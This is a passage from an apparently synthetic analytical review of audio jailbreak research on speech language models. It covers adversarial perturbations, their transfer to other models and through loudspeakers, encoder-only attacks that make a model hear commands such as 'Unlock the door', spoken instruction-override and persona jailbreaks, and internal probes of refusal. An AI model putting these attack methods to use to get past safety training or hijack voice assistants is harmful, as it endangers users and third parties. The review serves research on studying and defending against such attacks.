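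*SPIRIT* and the audit by Chen and colleagues limit how much each audio sample can change instead of reporting decibels. For speech with a typical amplitude of a tenth of full scale, those limits would allow perturbations as loud as about 6 dB and 20 dB below the speech, respectively, though the actual perturbations may be quieter. *SPIRIT* also allowed ten times as many updates per recording as *SpeechGuard*, and Chen and colleagues allowed thirty times as many. The high success rates on public models therefore do not show that changes as faint as those in *SpeechGuard* would make these models comply.

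Djanibekov and colleagues tried to measure how much their perturbations damaged the words. Whisper, a speech recogniser, got 6% to 17% of the words wrong in the attacked recordings, depending on the subject, compared with at most 4% when random noise of a larger amplitude was added. It made disproportionately many errors on the words that made a request dangerous, and in one transcript it replaced an explosive device with a van. However, both attacked models use Whisper's encoder, so perturbations computed against them are likely to cause errors in Whisper too, which makes the error rates weak evidence of what a person would hear.

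Most of the attacked models are old for this field. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni date from 2024, and the newest, Qwen3-Omni, is from 2025. Fang and colleagues tested 50 requests in two synthetic voices, and Qwen3-Omni refused all of them when the speech was unaltered. Their attack then succeeded on 87%, the highest rate among their three models, and on 76.5% of 200 requests from another collection. Refusing ordinary speech more reliably did not make the model resistant to computed changes in the sound. However, a more capable model may also give fuller answers, which a judge is more likely to count as compliance.

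The reruns suggest that attacks do not transfer easily from one model to another. AdvWave had an 88% success rate on Qwen2-Audio in its inventors' tests, but in the reruns it reached only 45% on Qwen3-Omni and 4% on Qwen2.5-Omni. Part of the drop may be due to a lack of tuning, since researchers have little reason to tune a competing method well, so the low figures are weak evidence that the newer models are safer.

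### A fragile perturbation and a robust attack

To test whether the jailbreak depends on particular frequencies, Chen and colleagues divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands, deleted one band at a time, and added the rest back to the original speech. The attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio fell from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%. Deleting the highest band lowered it the most, to 5.4%.

It is unclear whether the jailbreak depends specifically on high frequencies. The highest bands were also the widest and held more of the perturbation's energy, and energy alone predicted the ranking of the bands almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95). When Chen and colleagues redrew the boundaries so that each band held the same energy, the attack succeeded 7% to 16% of the time whichever band they deleted. A finer division into sixteen bands again pointed to a narrow band near the top of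 the range, but they had no matched control at that resolution.

Every band of the perturbation seems to matter. Keeping only one band left success near zero. In a sample of 50 requests, adding the bands back from least to most important gave 28% success with seven of the eight and 80% with all of them. Lower volume is not the main reason why removing bands reduces success, since success stayed between 75% and 79% when the team turned the whole perturbation down to remove as much energy as deleting a band would. This control is limited, because turning a sound down slightly changes its waveform much less than cutting out a band does, but it shows that a slightly quieter copy still works.

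In the linear example of the previous section, losing an eighth of the contributions would reduce the shift in the score by about an eighth. Here the effect nearly vanished. Either the perturbation is only just strong enough to stop the model from refusing, or its components depend strongly on one another. Both are plausible, because the optimisation adjusts each component in the presence of all the others and doesn't favour perturbations that still work when part of them is lost.

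An attacker who knows that some frequencies are unavailable can compute a new perturbation from the rest. In a pilot with 20 requests on which the full attack had succeeded in an earlier run, Chen and colleagues restricted the attack to random sets of frequencies covering about half the spectrum and optimised it again. Success averaged 86% over 20 such sets, compared with 95% for the full spectrum. It was 25% when the attack could use only the top band and 0% when it could use only a middle band, so the attack needs a fair amount of the spectrum but doesn't depend on any particular half.

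Fang and colleagues similarly found that limiting an attack to parts of a recording works much better during optimisation than afterwards. They divided each recording into short segments and let each update change only the quarter of the segments with the strongest gradients. This attack succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3-Omni, against 87% when every update could change the whole recording. When they instead computed a full perturbation and then deleted everything outside the most important quarter, success fell to 1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the restricted attack could choose different segments at each update and so end up changing more than a quarter of the recording.

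Even an undamaged perturbation can fail when conditions change slightly. Chen and colleagues obtained their main results with the model always picking its most likely next token. When it instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat systems often do, success varied between 56% and 75% over three runs. Reloading the model also affected the results. Under a tighter limit on loudness, attacks succeeded on 84% of 50 requests during optimisation, but on only 32% when the team loaded the model afresh and retested the recordings. Under a looser limit, success fell from 76% to 40%. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. Success rates measured only during optimisation may therefore overstate how well the finished recordings work.

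This fragility helps to explain why Peri and colleagues found that random noise added by a defender disrupted most of their perturbations, and that perturbations computed for one model seldom worked on another. The fragility offers much less protection against an attacker who can recompute the perturbation for the altered conditions. A defender also couldn't simply copy the band-deletion experiment, because Chen and colleagues removed frequencies only from the perturbation, whereas a filter in a real product receives the speech and perturbation mixed together and would cut into both.

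### The missing comparison with text

*On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) includes part of the text control that SpeechGuard lacks. The harmful request was always written, and the attacker could add a string of tokens to it, alter an accompanying audio clip, or do both. The clips contained an audiobook, telephone conversations or music. The text attack used the token search of Zou and colleagues, and the audio attack used projected gradient descent. Both ran for the same number of updates on four models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemma 3n.

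Attacks on audio alone were consistently weaker than attacks on text alone. Adding a short string to the text made Qwen2-Audio comply with 90.9% of the test requests and Qwen2.5-Omni with 59%. This is evidence against the view that continuous input is always easier to attack. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens perturbations before they reach the language model.

The audio attack faced harder conditions than in the other studies, though. The team computed one perturbation from eight requests and tested it on 480 others, while the high rates reported above come from perturbations each made for a single recording. The limit on the change to each sample was also a tenth of that in the audit by Chen and colleagues. And since the request was in writing, the audio attack could not change the words that the model was meant to refuse. The experiment shows that a tightly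 limited, general-purpose audio attack is less effective than a general-purpose text attack, but not which channel is weaker when an attacker prepares each input separately.

To compare AdvWave with attacks that change only the wording, Kang and colleagues computed text jailbreaks on text backbones and had a synthetic voice read them aloud, without altering the audio. On Qwen2-Audio, the method of Zou and colleagues, which tends to produce gibberish, succeeded on only 6.9% of requests. AutoDAN, which produces readable text, reached 72.3%, fairly close to AdvWave's 88.4%. On SpeechGPT, however, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.1% of requests and AdvWave on 60.3%. The advantage of altering the sound instead of the wording evidently depends on the model.

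Krishnan and colleagues optimised the added text string and the audio together, and success rates were 1.5 to 20 times those of attacks using only one of the two. On Gemma 3n, text attacks succeeded only 3.0% of the time, even with a string four times as long as the one used on the Qwen models, and audio alone affected the model only weakly. The combined attack succeeded when the audio was long enough, most clearly with music.

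## Do the attacks work on other requests, other models and closed products?

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from attackers who computed a perturbation for one recording on one model and gave the altered file directly to that model. An attacker might instead want to reuse a perturbation on a new request, try it on a model whose weights are secret, or play it through a loudspeaker. Perturbations can work on new requests and after playback in a room if the attacker computes them for those uses. They work much less reliably on other models, and researchers who tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio could not get it to comply with any harmful request.

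### New requests

Peri and colleagues tried SpeechGuard's perturbations on new questions and new models. For each new question, they picked ten perturbations that had already jailbroken the model on other questions, cut or repeated them to match the length of the new recording, and counted a success if any of the ten worked. The table compares both sets of results with those for random noise, which had three tries per recording.

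| Attacked model | Perturbation from another question, best of ten | Perturbation from another model | Random noise, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 5.1% | 0–3.7% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, first trained to transcribe | 5.1% | 1.7–6.0% | 1.7–2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.2% | 14.2–19.5% | 2.7–3.4% |
| Mistral-7B with written safety training | 7.9% | 6.6–11.9% | 5.0–7.3% |
| SpeechGPT | – | 6.3–10.4% | 20.3–22.2% |

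On new questions, the perturbations seem to work slightly better than noise, but they were tried more times. If the tries are independent, the perturbations' 8.2% over ten tries is about 0.9% per try, and noise's 3.4% over three tries is about 1.1%. By this estimate, one reused perturbation was no more effective than one addition of noise on three of the four models.

Peri and colleagues computed each of these perturbations for one recording, so there was little reason to expect it to work on another. An attacker who wants a universal perturbation, which works on many requests, can average the loss over several requests or recordings at each update, which favours changes that help with most of them. *Acoustic Interference* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which typically produces a snippet to play before or after any request, from attacks that apply the same acoustic settings to every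 recording.

Gupta and colleagues computed universal perturbations for SALMONN. They optimised the audio with an empty written prompt to make 66 hateful sentences more likely, then combined it with harmful written requests that the model normally refused. A one-second snippet computed on four recordings and placed before a fifth succeeded 28.3% of the time on average. A snippet computed on all five recordings and played alone succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 8% for random noise. It also led to toxic answers to 14 of 24 harmless prompts, which suggests that it pushes the model towards hateful language in general. SALMONN was the only model tested, and its backbone, Vicuna, is also vulnerable to many text jailbreaks.

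*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested universal perturbations on spoken requests. It considered an attacker who speaks the harmful request and one who can only play a sound after somebody else has spoken. In the main tests of the second case, the attacker tried to make the model answer a harmless question with a fixed, rude refusal, which is an attack on helpfulness. On Qwen-Audio, the universal attacks succeeded at least 73% of the time on requests and questions not used to optimise them.

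When the team computed the sound for the rude refusal from a single question instead of several, its success on other questions fell to nearly zero. This fits Peri and colleagues' poor results with perturbations computed for single recordings. The team also allowed its universal perturbations to be much louder than SpeechGuard's. For speech with a typical amplitude of a tenth of full scale, the limit used for harmful requests would allow a perturbation only 14 dB below the speech, though the actual perturbations may be quieter.

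### Other models

In SpeechGuard, attacks transferred most clearly to the model built on the released Mistral-7B. Perturbations made using the other three models succeeded on it 14% to 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for the most effective of three noise levels. All four models used the same speech encoder and similar training data, which favoured the attacker, but perturbations made using the Mistral models still almost never worked on the models built on Flan-T5-XL.

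SpeechGPT is a more realistic target because other researchers built it. Perturbations transferred from two other models succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4% of the recordings. Random noise, the control, succeeded on more than 20%, even at 60 dB, which is close to the loudness of the perturbations. These results are therefore not evidence that the attack transferred.

They don't show that the perturbations were worse than noise either, because the noise had three tries. If p is the chance that a single dose of the 30 dB noise succeeds, and the tries are independent, then

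1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.203, so p ≈ 0.073

For the quieter noise, p is about 0.08. Both values are close to the success rates of the transferred perturbations. The true success rate from adding noise once is probably somewhat higher, because some recordings are easier to jailbreak than others and repeated successes tend to fall on the same ones.

In a larger test, Chen, Song and colleagues computed perturbations on eight public models with continuous speech input and tried them on the other models, including two that use discrete speech tokens, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. They gave each altered recording to the target ten times and left out requests that the target answered without an attack. The table shows six of the ten targets, with ranges across the models used to compute the perturbations. The last column is inferred from the percentages, which are possible only with certain numbers of requests.

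| Target | Successful tries | Requests with a success in ten tries | Requests tested, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0–1.8% | 0–4% | 50 |
| SpeechGPT | 1.4–5.0% | 9.1–20.5% | 44 |
| Mini-Omni | 11.0–20.3% | 35.0–57.5% | 40 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 10.7–28.6% | 10.7–28.6% | 28 |
| BLSP | 23.1–53.9% | 23.1–53.9% | 13 |
| SALMONN | 10.0–36.7% | 33.3–100% | 3 |

The highest rates rest on very few requests. The 100% for SALMONN seems to mean three out of three, because the model had already answered nearly all of the 50 requests in ordinary speech. Qwen2-Audio, which refused practically all of them, was also the hardest target. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers trained it on private data. Another possible explanation is that models with weak refusals comply after almost any disturbance to the audio. A random-noise control would help test this, but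 the team reports none for the transfer results. On SpeechGPT, the team's best result after ten tries is about the same as what Peri and colleagues got from noise after three tries, though the two studies used different requests and different judges.

*GRM* (2026), which introduces an attack that alters selected frequency bands, also reports that the attack usually succeeds less often on a new model. Perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-Omni were an exception, succeeding about 71% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70% on MERaLiON. They also damaged the speech, with word error rates of 43% and 29%. According to *GRM*, these perturbations covered more of the spectrum, which may explain the better transfer and the greater damage.

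### Through a loudspeaker

When someone plays a recording in a room, the microphone picks up both the direct sound and its echoes. The echoes blur the perturbation, whose effect may depend on the exact value of each audio sample. Gupta and colleagues played nine of their altered recordings through a speaker in a quiet room and re-recorded them with a phone. The average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%, not far above the 8% for random noise.

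Chen, Song and colleagues prepared their attack for echoes by simulating several rooms during optimisation, so that the perturbation had to work with different patterns of echoes. They tested it in a real room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and noise from traffic and conversation. When a smart speaker played the sound two metres from the phone recording it, the attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to Qwen-Audio. This probably means seven out of eight requests, because the transfer results imply that Qwen-Audio had refused only eight of the 50 in ordinary speech.

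The attack that forces a rude refusal depended even more on the simulated echoes. It never worked through the air without them, even though the team set no limit on its loudness. With them, it succeeded at least once in ten tries on 70% to 100% of questions to Qwen-Audio, depending on where the loudspeakers stood. Across eight models, the share of successful tries fell from 66% to 84% at one metre to 22% to 44% at three metres. These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because making a model repeat a fixed phrase is easier than making it fully answer a harmful request.

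People in the room might notice the attack. Thirty listeners judged 83% of the altered recordings to be harmful when the attacker had not tried to hide the purpose. When the attacker used music or sound effects instead of a spoken request, listeners heard no instruction in 90% of the recordings.

### Access to the encoder alone

A company may keep its backbone secret but use a public speech encoder, such as Whisper's. An attacker could then compute gradients through the encoder, although the rest of the product remains a black box. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested how much control this gives. They recorded a target phrase t in a synthetic voice and searched for a single perturbation δ that would make the encoder E produce nearly the same vectors for any speech x:

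E(x + δ) ≈ E(t)

If the match is close enough, the backbone receives almost the same input as if somebody had spoken the target phrase. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the backbone. The attack used half the memory of one through the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast, because it skips the backbone, which is the largest part of the model.

Ziv and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of three phrases, using recordings of people reading aloud. They tested each perturbation on Qwen2-Audio with 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, which included unfamiliar speakers, several accents and one-second commands. On average, the perturbations made the model transcribe the speech as "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time, as "I will delete your data" 91.5% of the time and as the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" 72.8% of the time. Random noise of the same maximum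 size never produced any of these phrases. The team counted only exact matches, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing, but also accepted common misspellings of the wake phrase.

The attack changes which words the model recognises, but the experiment does not test whether the attack can overcome a refusal. If the perturbation perfectly imitated a spoken harmful request, a safety-trained backbone should refuse it as it would the real speech. Someone who can already speak to the assistant would therefore gain little from the attack. The main danger is to other users, because an attacker could replace their words with a command that the assistant would carry out.

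Ziv and colleagues argue that one perturbation could work on every product that shares an encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio. Further training a copied encoder changes its weights, which may weaken the attack. SpeechGuard shows that attacks may not transfer even when the encoder is identical. Its four models had the same frozen encoder, yet perturbations computed through one complete model often failed on the others, probably because they relied on details of that model's adapter and backbone. A perturbation that imitates a phrase at the encoder's output avoids this dependence, but it can only convey to the backbone something that a person could have said.

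### Closed products

Chen, Song and colleagues attacked GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights are secret, with perturbations computed on each of their eight public models. The success rate on harmful requests was 0%. They attribute this to OpenAI's safety training and possible filters on the model's input and output. But the perturbations also did very poorly on Qwen2-Audio, so the attack may have failed only because the perturbations didn't transfer.

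The attack that forces a rude refusal did better. Depending on the public model used, it worked at least once in ten tries on 13% to 34% of questions. However, the added sound included a voice telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and give the rude refusal. GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have followed this spoken instruction even without the perturbation.

Reworded requests have worked better than perturbations on closed products. The attacker changes the request itself, for instance by wrapping it in a story, and has a person or a synthetic voice read it aloud. This needs no access to gradients and can exploit the same weaknesses in speech as in text. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that spoken requests rewritten with PAP, a method that makes them more persuasive, had an average success rate of 71% across the models tested.

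In tests by Chen, Song and colleagues, text jailbreaks succeeded only 9.1% of the time when spoken to models that take in speech directly, compared with 42.7% as text. Some were too long for the speech encoder, and others contained strings that the synthetic voice could not pronounce. The benchmark *AHELM* (2025) tested models on spoken jailbreaks that researchers had written for GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 98% and 99% of them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53%. OpenAI may have patched its models against these jailbreaks, as *AHELM* points out, so the high refusal rates might not hold for new ones.

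Tone of voice can also matter when the words stay the same. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), changing the delivery led GPT-4o to comply in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%), compared with roughly 2% for control recordings with the same words.

*Now You Hear Me* (2026) combined a narrative with a chosen style of delivery. On GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, its success rates were about 5% to 11% higher than AdvWave's in relative terms. The paper concludes that wording and delivery transfer better than direct changes to the sound. That may be true, but outsiders can't get gradients from these products, so AdvWave could not have been used on them in its white-box form. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well a perturbation computed on the product itself would work.

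### What developers report about voice safety

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o mentions anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour, including refusals, became less robust when the audio had background noise, echoes or poor recording quality, or when the model was interrupted while speaking. In the last phase of testing before release, 65 red teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, talked to the model in real time.

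OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about ordinary speech. On deliberately difficult prompts turned into synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety on requests about illicit behaviour, up from 0.63 for the previous voice model. On difficult prompts from real users, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.97. OpenAI says it transcribed the users' recordings before generating the responses, so the model may not have received the original sound. If it received only the transcript, the test would miss any effect of noise or tone.

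Google DeepMind (2026) says in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live that a range of evaluations and red teaming helped improve the model. The Gemini 3.5 Audio card, published in August 2026, contains the same general statement.

For GPT-Live, the red teaming also covered "audio-specific perturbations". OpenAI reports that follow-up rounds confirmed its fixes for earlier problems, but gives no success rate for these perturbations. It also does not say whether testers computed them with gradients or just added noise and echoes. The red teamers tested the models without the product's outer safeguards. In the released product, separate checks monitor the user's input and the model's output during the conversation, and can interrupt a response or end the call. Even if a perturbation made the model comply, the output check could still block the harmful answer.

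## Does speech weaken refusals even when nobody alters the sound?

Speech weakens refusals severely in some models and hardly at all in others. Most of the attacks described so far changed the sound or the wording. But if refusals learned from written examples don't carry over to speech, a user could get a harmful answer just by reading the request aloud. The most direct test compares the same model's responses to the same request in writing and in ordinary speech.

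### The same requests, typed and spoken

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve speech language models with 11,316 written inputs and 245,355 recordings. These include eight kinds of jailbreak, four from work on text models and four that start from audio. The benchmark's core is a set of 50 plain harmful requests, which a synthetic voice also read aloud. On average, the models complied with 14.2% of these requests when typed and 16.3% when spoken.

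The small difference in the averages hides a very large one in a single model. LLaMA-Omni complied with 2% of the typed requests and 66% of the spoken ones, or 1 and 33 out of 50. Qwen2-Audio went from 0% to 4%, a difference of two requests that could easily be chance. If both averages give the twelve models equal weight, we can work out the rates for the eleven models other than LLaMA-Omni:

typed: (12 × 14.2 − 2) / 11 ≈ 15.3%

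spoken: (12 × 16.3 − 66) / 11 ≈ 11.8%

So the other models complied slightly less often with speech than with text, though this difference is also small enough to be chance.

LLaMA-Omni is the clearest case of refusals failing to carry over from text to speech. It refused nearly all of the requests when they were written but answered two-thirds of them when they were spoken. Three of the studies discussed earlier found that it answered about half of the harmful requests in unaltered speech, although *SPIRIT* found that it answered none.

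LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both receive continuous vectors from Whisper's encoder, so neither the encoder nor the continuous input alone can explain why one model lost most of its refusals in speech and the other kept them. The models differ in their backbones, their adapters and the training that taught each backbone to use speech. Any of these differences could be responsible, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

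### Safe answers and misunderstood questions

Jailbreaks designed for text models worked less well when spoken. In tests by Peng and colleagues, these prompts succeeded 49.7% of the time when typed and 37.5% when a synthetic voice read them aloud. Chen, Song and colleagues had found a larger drop.

It would be a mistake to conclude that models are more careful when listening. A model can also fail to comply because it did not catch the request. Suppose a model understands a share u of the spoken requests well enough to answer them, and complies with a share c of those it understands. Its measured compliance is then

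u × c

The eleven models above could have complied less often in speech only because they misunderstood some of the spoken requests. If they understood every typed request and were equally willing to comply in speech and in writing, understanding 77% of the spoken requests would lower their compliance from 15.3% to 11.8%. For the text jailbreaks, understanding about 75% would account for the fall from 49.7% to 37.5%. If they understood every typed request but less than those shares of the spoken ones, they were more willing to comply in speech.

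These are plausible, but they are not estimates of how well the models understood speech. In SpeechGuard, more than a quarter of SpeechGPT's safe responses were irrelevant to the question. Long jailbreaks are probably harder to follow than short questions, because the model has to understand an invented scenario as well as the request inside it. A judge that checks only for harmful content will count every misunderstanding as a safe response.

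### Speech models and their backbones

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared speech language models with the text models they were built on, known as their backbones. It used 350 harmful questions in seven categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, and asked each question five times. The questions came in three forms: typed alone, typed with an instruction to give detailed steps, and spoken by a synthetic voice with much the same instruction in writing. The table gives the share of all attempts that produced a harmful response, as judged by the language model Llama Guard 3. It has no backbone result for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google has not released that model's backbone.

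| Model and input | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-7B | SALMONN-13B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, typed question | 2.2% | 2.2% | 40.0% | 21.3% | – |
| Speech model, typed question | 7.5% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Backbone, typed question and instruction | 7.1% | 7.1% | 61.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Speech model, typed question and instruction | 19.5% | 10.9% | 50.5% | 62.6% | 0.1% |
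| Speech model, spoken question and typed instruction | 56.7% | 28.1% | 52.1% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The paper's best-known figure is an average attack success rate of 69.14% on spoken questions for the four public models. A question counts as a success if any of the five attempts produced a harmful response. The average per attempt is 51.4%.

For the two Qwen models, the table shows roughly how much each change contributed to the rise in harmful responses. Qwen-Audio's backbone gave harmful responses to 2.2% of the typed questions. With the questions still typed, training the backbone into a speech model raised this to 7.5%, and adding an instruction to give detailed steps raised it by another 12 percentage points. Moving the questions from text to speech added 37 points. For Qwen2-Audio, the corresponding increases were about 4, 4 and 17 points. In both models, the move to speech accounts for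 about two-thirds of the total rise. The rest comes from a general weakening of refusals during speech training and from the wording of the prompt.

However, the effect of speech seems to depend heavily on that typed instruction. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio the spoken questions without any written text, harmful responses fell from 28.1% to 10.1%. That is only 3.5 points above the 6.6% for the same questions typed on their own, and close to the four-point difference in *JALMBench*. One possible explanation is that the model bases its refusals mainly on the written part of a prompt, so it is less likely to refuse when a harmless typed instruction accompanies a harmful spoken question. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and the model might also give fewer harmful responses without a typed instruction because it describes or transcribes the recording instead of answering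 the question.

These rates for Qwen2-Audio are still higher than the 0% to 4% that other studies found with unaltered speech. This is probably partly because a model could reasonably answer some of the questions, such as one about producing adult content commercially. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may raise false alarms. They also had the models choose tokens at random, which gives more varied responses.

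The SALMONN models show that a model can look safe because it fails to follow the question. Their backbone, Vicuna, has such weak safety training that Yang and colleagues do not count it as safety-trained. With five tries at each typed question, the smaller Vicuna model gave a harmful response to 68.2% of the questions, while SALMONN-7B gave one to only 32.8%. The switch to speech should not have made the model more careful, and Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to SALMONN's many irrelevant answers.

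The opening words of the responses to the spoken questions support this reading. Qwen2-Audio's safe responses were mostly explicit refusals that opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry". SALMONN-7B's safe responses began with largely the same words as its harmful ones, so it was apparently answering every question, often without addressing what was asked. Asking the questions in speech instead of text raised SALMONN's rate of harmful responses by only 2 to 6 points, probably because it rarely refused the text versions.

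### When the sound contains no words

Yang and colleagues also typed the harmful question in full and added a recording of only silence or random noise, lasting 2 to 14 seconds. For Qwen-Audio, the share of questions that received a harmful response in at least one of five tries changed by up to 32.6 percentage points, although the wording stayed the same. Silence affected only the two Qwen models, whereas random noise affected all four public models.

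The 32.6-point change is the largest among many combinations of sound and length, so it overstates the typical effect. But it shows that merely adding audio can disturb a refusal of a typed request. Neither of the two main explanations fits this perfectly, because the harmful words are in the form on which the model learned to refuse, and no attacker has computed a change to the audio. It seems more likely that the extra vectors put the model in a state that its safety training rarely covered.

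Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost everything in these tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start instead of adding speech to a finished text model, but they could not confirm how it was trained. Another possible explanation they give is Google's safety filter, which can block a request regardless of how the model would respond. A further experiment with 50 questions suggests that the protection was weaker than it first appeared. The team disguised the one harmful word in each question and separated it from the rest of the request. Gemini gave harmful responses in 10.5% of attempts when the whole request was written, and in 43.2% when the disguised word was spoken and the rest was written.

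This is compatible with the finding that text jailbreaks work less well when spoken, because the two cases differ in how much the model has to understand by ear. When a synthetic voice reads out an entire jailbreak, the model can fail to follow it. Here the recording contained only one word, and the elaborate part of the request stayed in writing. Speech may therefore both hide harmful content from a safeguard and make it harder to understand, and which effect is stronger may depend on the length and difficulty of the recording.

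### The same request in many voices

Newer public models do better on plain speech. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, put 100 harmful requests to ten open models in synthetic speech, and the models complied with 7.1% on average. They also refused 17.1% of 100 harmless requests, so general caution may partly explain the low compliance rate. The models received only audio, so the result doesn't show whether they would have refused more of the same requests in writing.

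Compliance rose steeply when the attacker could try several voices. Feng and colleagues generated 20 versions of each request that differed in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. They counted an attack as successful if any version made the model comply, and 45.8% of attacks succeeded. The attacker needs only a speech synthesiser, not access to the model's gradients. Preparing and testing the 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for one plain recording.

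It is tempting to read the rise from 7.1% to 45.8% as the effect of unusual voices, but twenty tries give a model twenty chances to slip. If every try had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one in twenty would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.071)²⁰ ≈ 0.77

That calculation suggests that the varied voices did worse than plain repetition would have done, but it assumes that repeated tries are independent, which they are not. Yang and colleagues tried each question five times, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful responses in 28.1% of attempts when the question was spoken and the instruction was typed. If the tries had been independent, 81% of the questions would have produced at least one harmful response, but 56.7% did.

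The ideal control would play the same plain recording 20 times. In a fairly similar test, Feng and colleagues kept the original voice but varied the tempo, pitch, background noise, echo, compression and silence. With 20 versions per request, this succeeded 22.3% of the time, about half as often as the varied voices. So repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and how a request sounds probably matters.

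Even so, part of the effect may have little to do with sound. Some of the 20 versions were in other languages, so the words changed too. A model with weak safety training in a language might also comply with a typed request in that language. Rewording alone had a large effect in the same study, where spoken requests that a language model had placed inside a story succeeded 37.6% of the time on the first try.

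The results also don't measure how often real speakers would get harmful answers. Feng and colleagues used synthetic voices and requests from a collection written for text models, and they warn that these may not represent spontaneous speech, natural accents or ordinary microphones. Their figure of 45.8% describes what a persistent attacker can achieve, and someone who asks once in an unusual accent is presumably much less likely to get a harmful answer.

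### Signs of harm inside the model

When a model answers a harmful spoken request, its internal activations may contain no sign of the harm, or they may contain a clear sign that fails to trigger a refusal. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which happens in six speech language models, including Qwen2-Audio and Gemma 4 E4B.

For each model, they gathered harmful inputs that had drawn an unsafe response and harmless inputs that had drawn a safe one. At every layer of the backbone, they took the vector h at the last position of the input and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes the score

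s = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training examples, and a high score means "probably harmful". The team tested each probe on examples left out of training and measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Liao and colleagues measured the tendency to refuse by converting each layer's vectors into next-token probabilities and adding up those of tokens that typically begin a refusal. They averaged this sum over the whole response. The probes became better at separating harmful from harmless inputs in the middle and late layers, but the tendency to refuse stayed near zero even in the late layers. They call this the risk-to-refusal gap and used it to build a defence that detects the risk in a middle layer and strengthens refusal in later ones.

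The finding fits Billa's evidence that speech models form a transcript internally. If the words reach the backbone and their harmful meaning is detectable there, the failure occurs between that representation and the decision to refuse. Misrecognized speech would then not be the main problem, at least for the requests that the models answered.

Yang and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic view of Qwen-Audio by plotting its final-layer vectors in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups when typed but overlapped when spoken. The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same model, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a direction that separates the groups, while a probe searches for such a direction.

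A good linear probe score shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can tell the two groups apart, but not that the model uses this information. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the information and check whether the model's refusals change.

A good score also doesn't show that the information is about harm. The harmful inputs in *AEGIS* come from jailbreak collections, which include disguised requests, several languages and conversations between multiple speakers. On Qwen2-Audio, the multi-speaker jailbreaks succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% and 17% for the other two collections. If the harmless inputs were mostly short prompts in a single voice, a probe could do well by detecting length or the number of speakers. The team's detector kept working on jailbreak collections left out of its training, so it is less likely to rely on an accidental cue from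 one collection, but it could still rely on a cue that all the jailbreaks share.

The near-zero tendency to refuse is also less surprising than it sounds, because Liao and colleagues examined only successful jailbreaks, which excludes cases in which the model refused. Averaging over a whole response lowers the figure further, because a refusal usually appears in the first few words. The measure can still detect refusals, since it rose sharply in the late layers when the team switched on its defence. But Liao and colleagues describe both measures as proxies that may not fully capture how safety works inside the model.

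*AEGIS* used only audio inputs, so it cannot show whether speech in particular weakens refusals. Testing that would require the same measurements on typed versions of the same requests. If a probe trained only on typed requests also detected harm in spoken ones, and the tendency to refuse was high for the typed versions but low for the spoken ones, that would be strong evidence that the meaning carries over to speech but the refusal does not. Earlier work that Liao and colleagues cite found that text models can also represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing might appear when a typed jailbreak succeeds.

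## Are discrete speech tokens safer than continuous features?

Rounding speech to discrete tokens makes an attack harder to compute, but nobody has shown that it stops an attacker who accounts for the rounding. In the available comparisons, models that round their input don't consistently resist attacks better than models that don't, which suggests that the continuous form of the input isn't the main weakness. Ordinary noise can also disturb tokens more than continuous features.

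### What rounding removes and what it magnifies

Suppose an encoder's vectors contain only two numbers, and two neighbouring codebook entries are a = (0, 0) and b = (1, 0). One frame of speech produces the vector h = (0.40, 0.10). The tokenizer picks the entry with the smaller squared distance to h. The table shows the effect of an attacker slightly raising the first number in h.

| Change | Vector | Squared distance to a | Squared distance to b | Token |
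|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.170 | 0.370 | a |
| 0.05 | (0.45, 0.10) | 0.213 | 0.313 | a |
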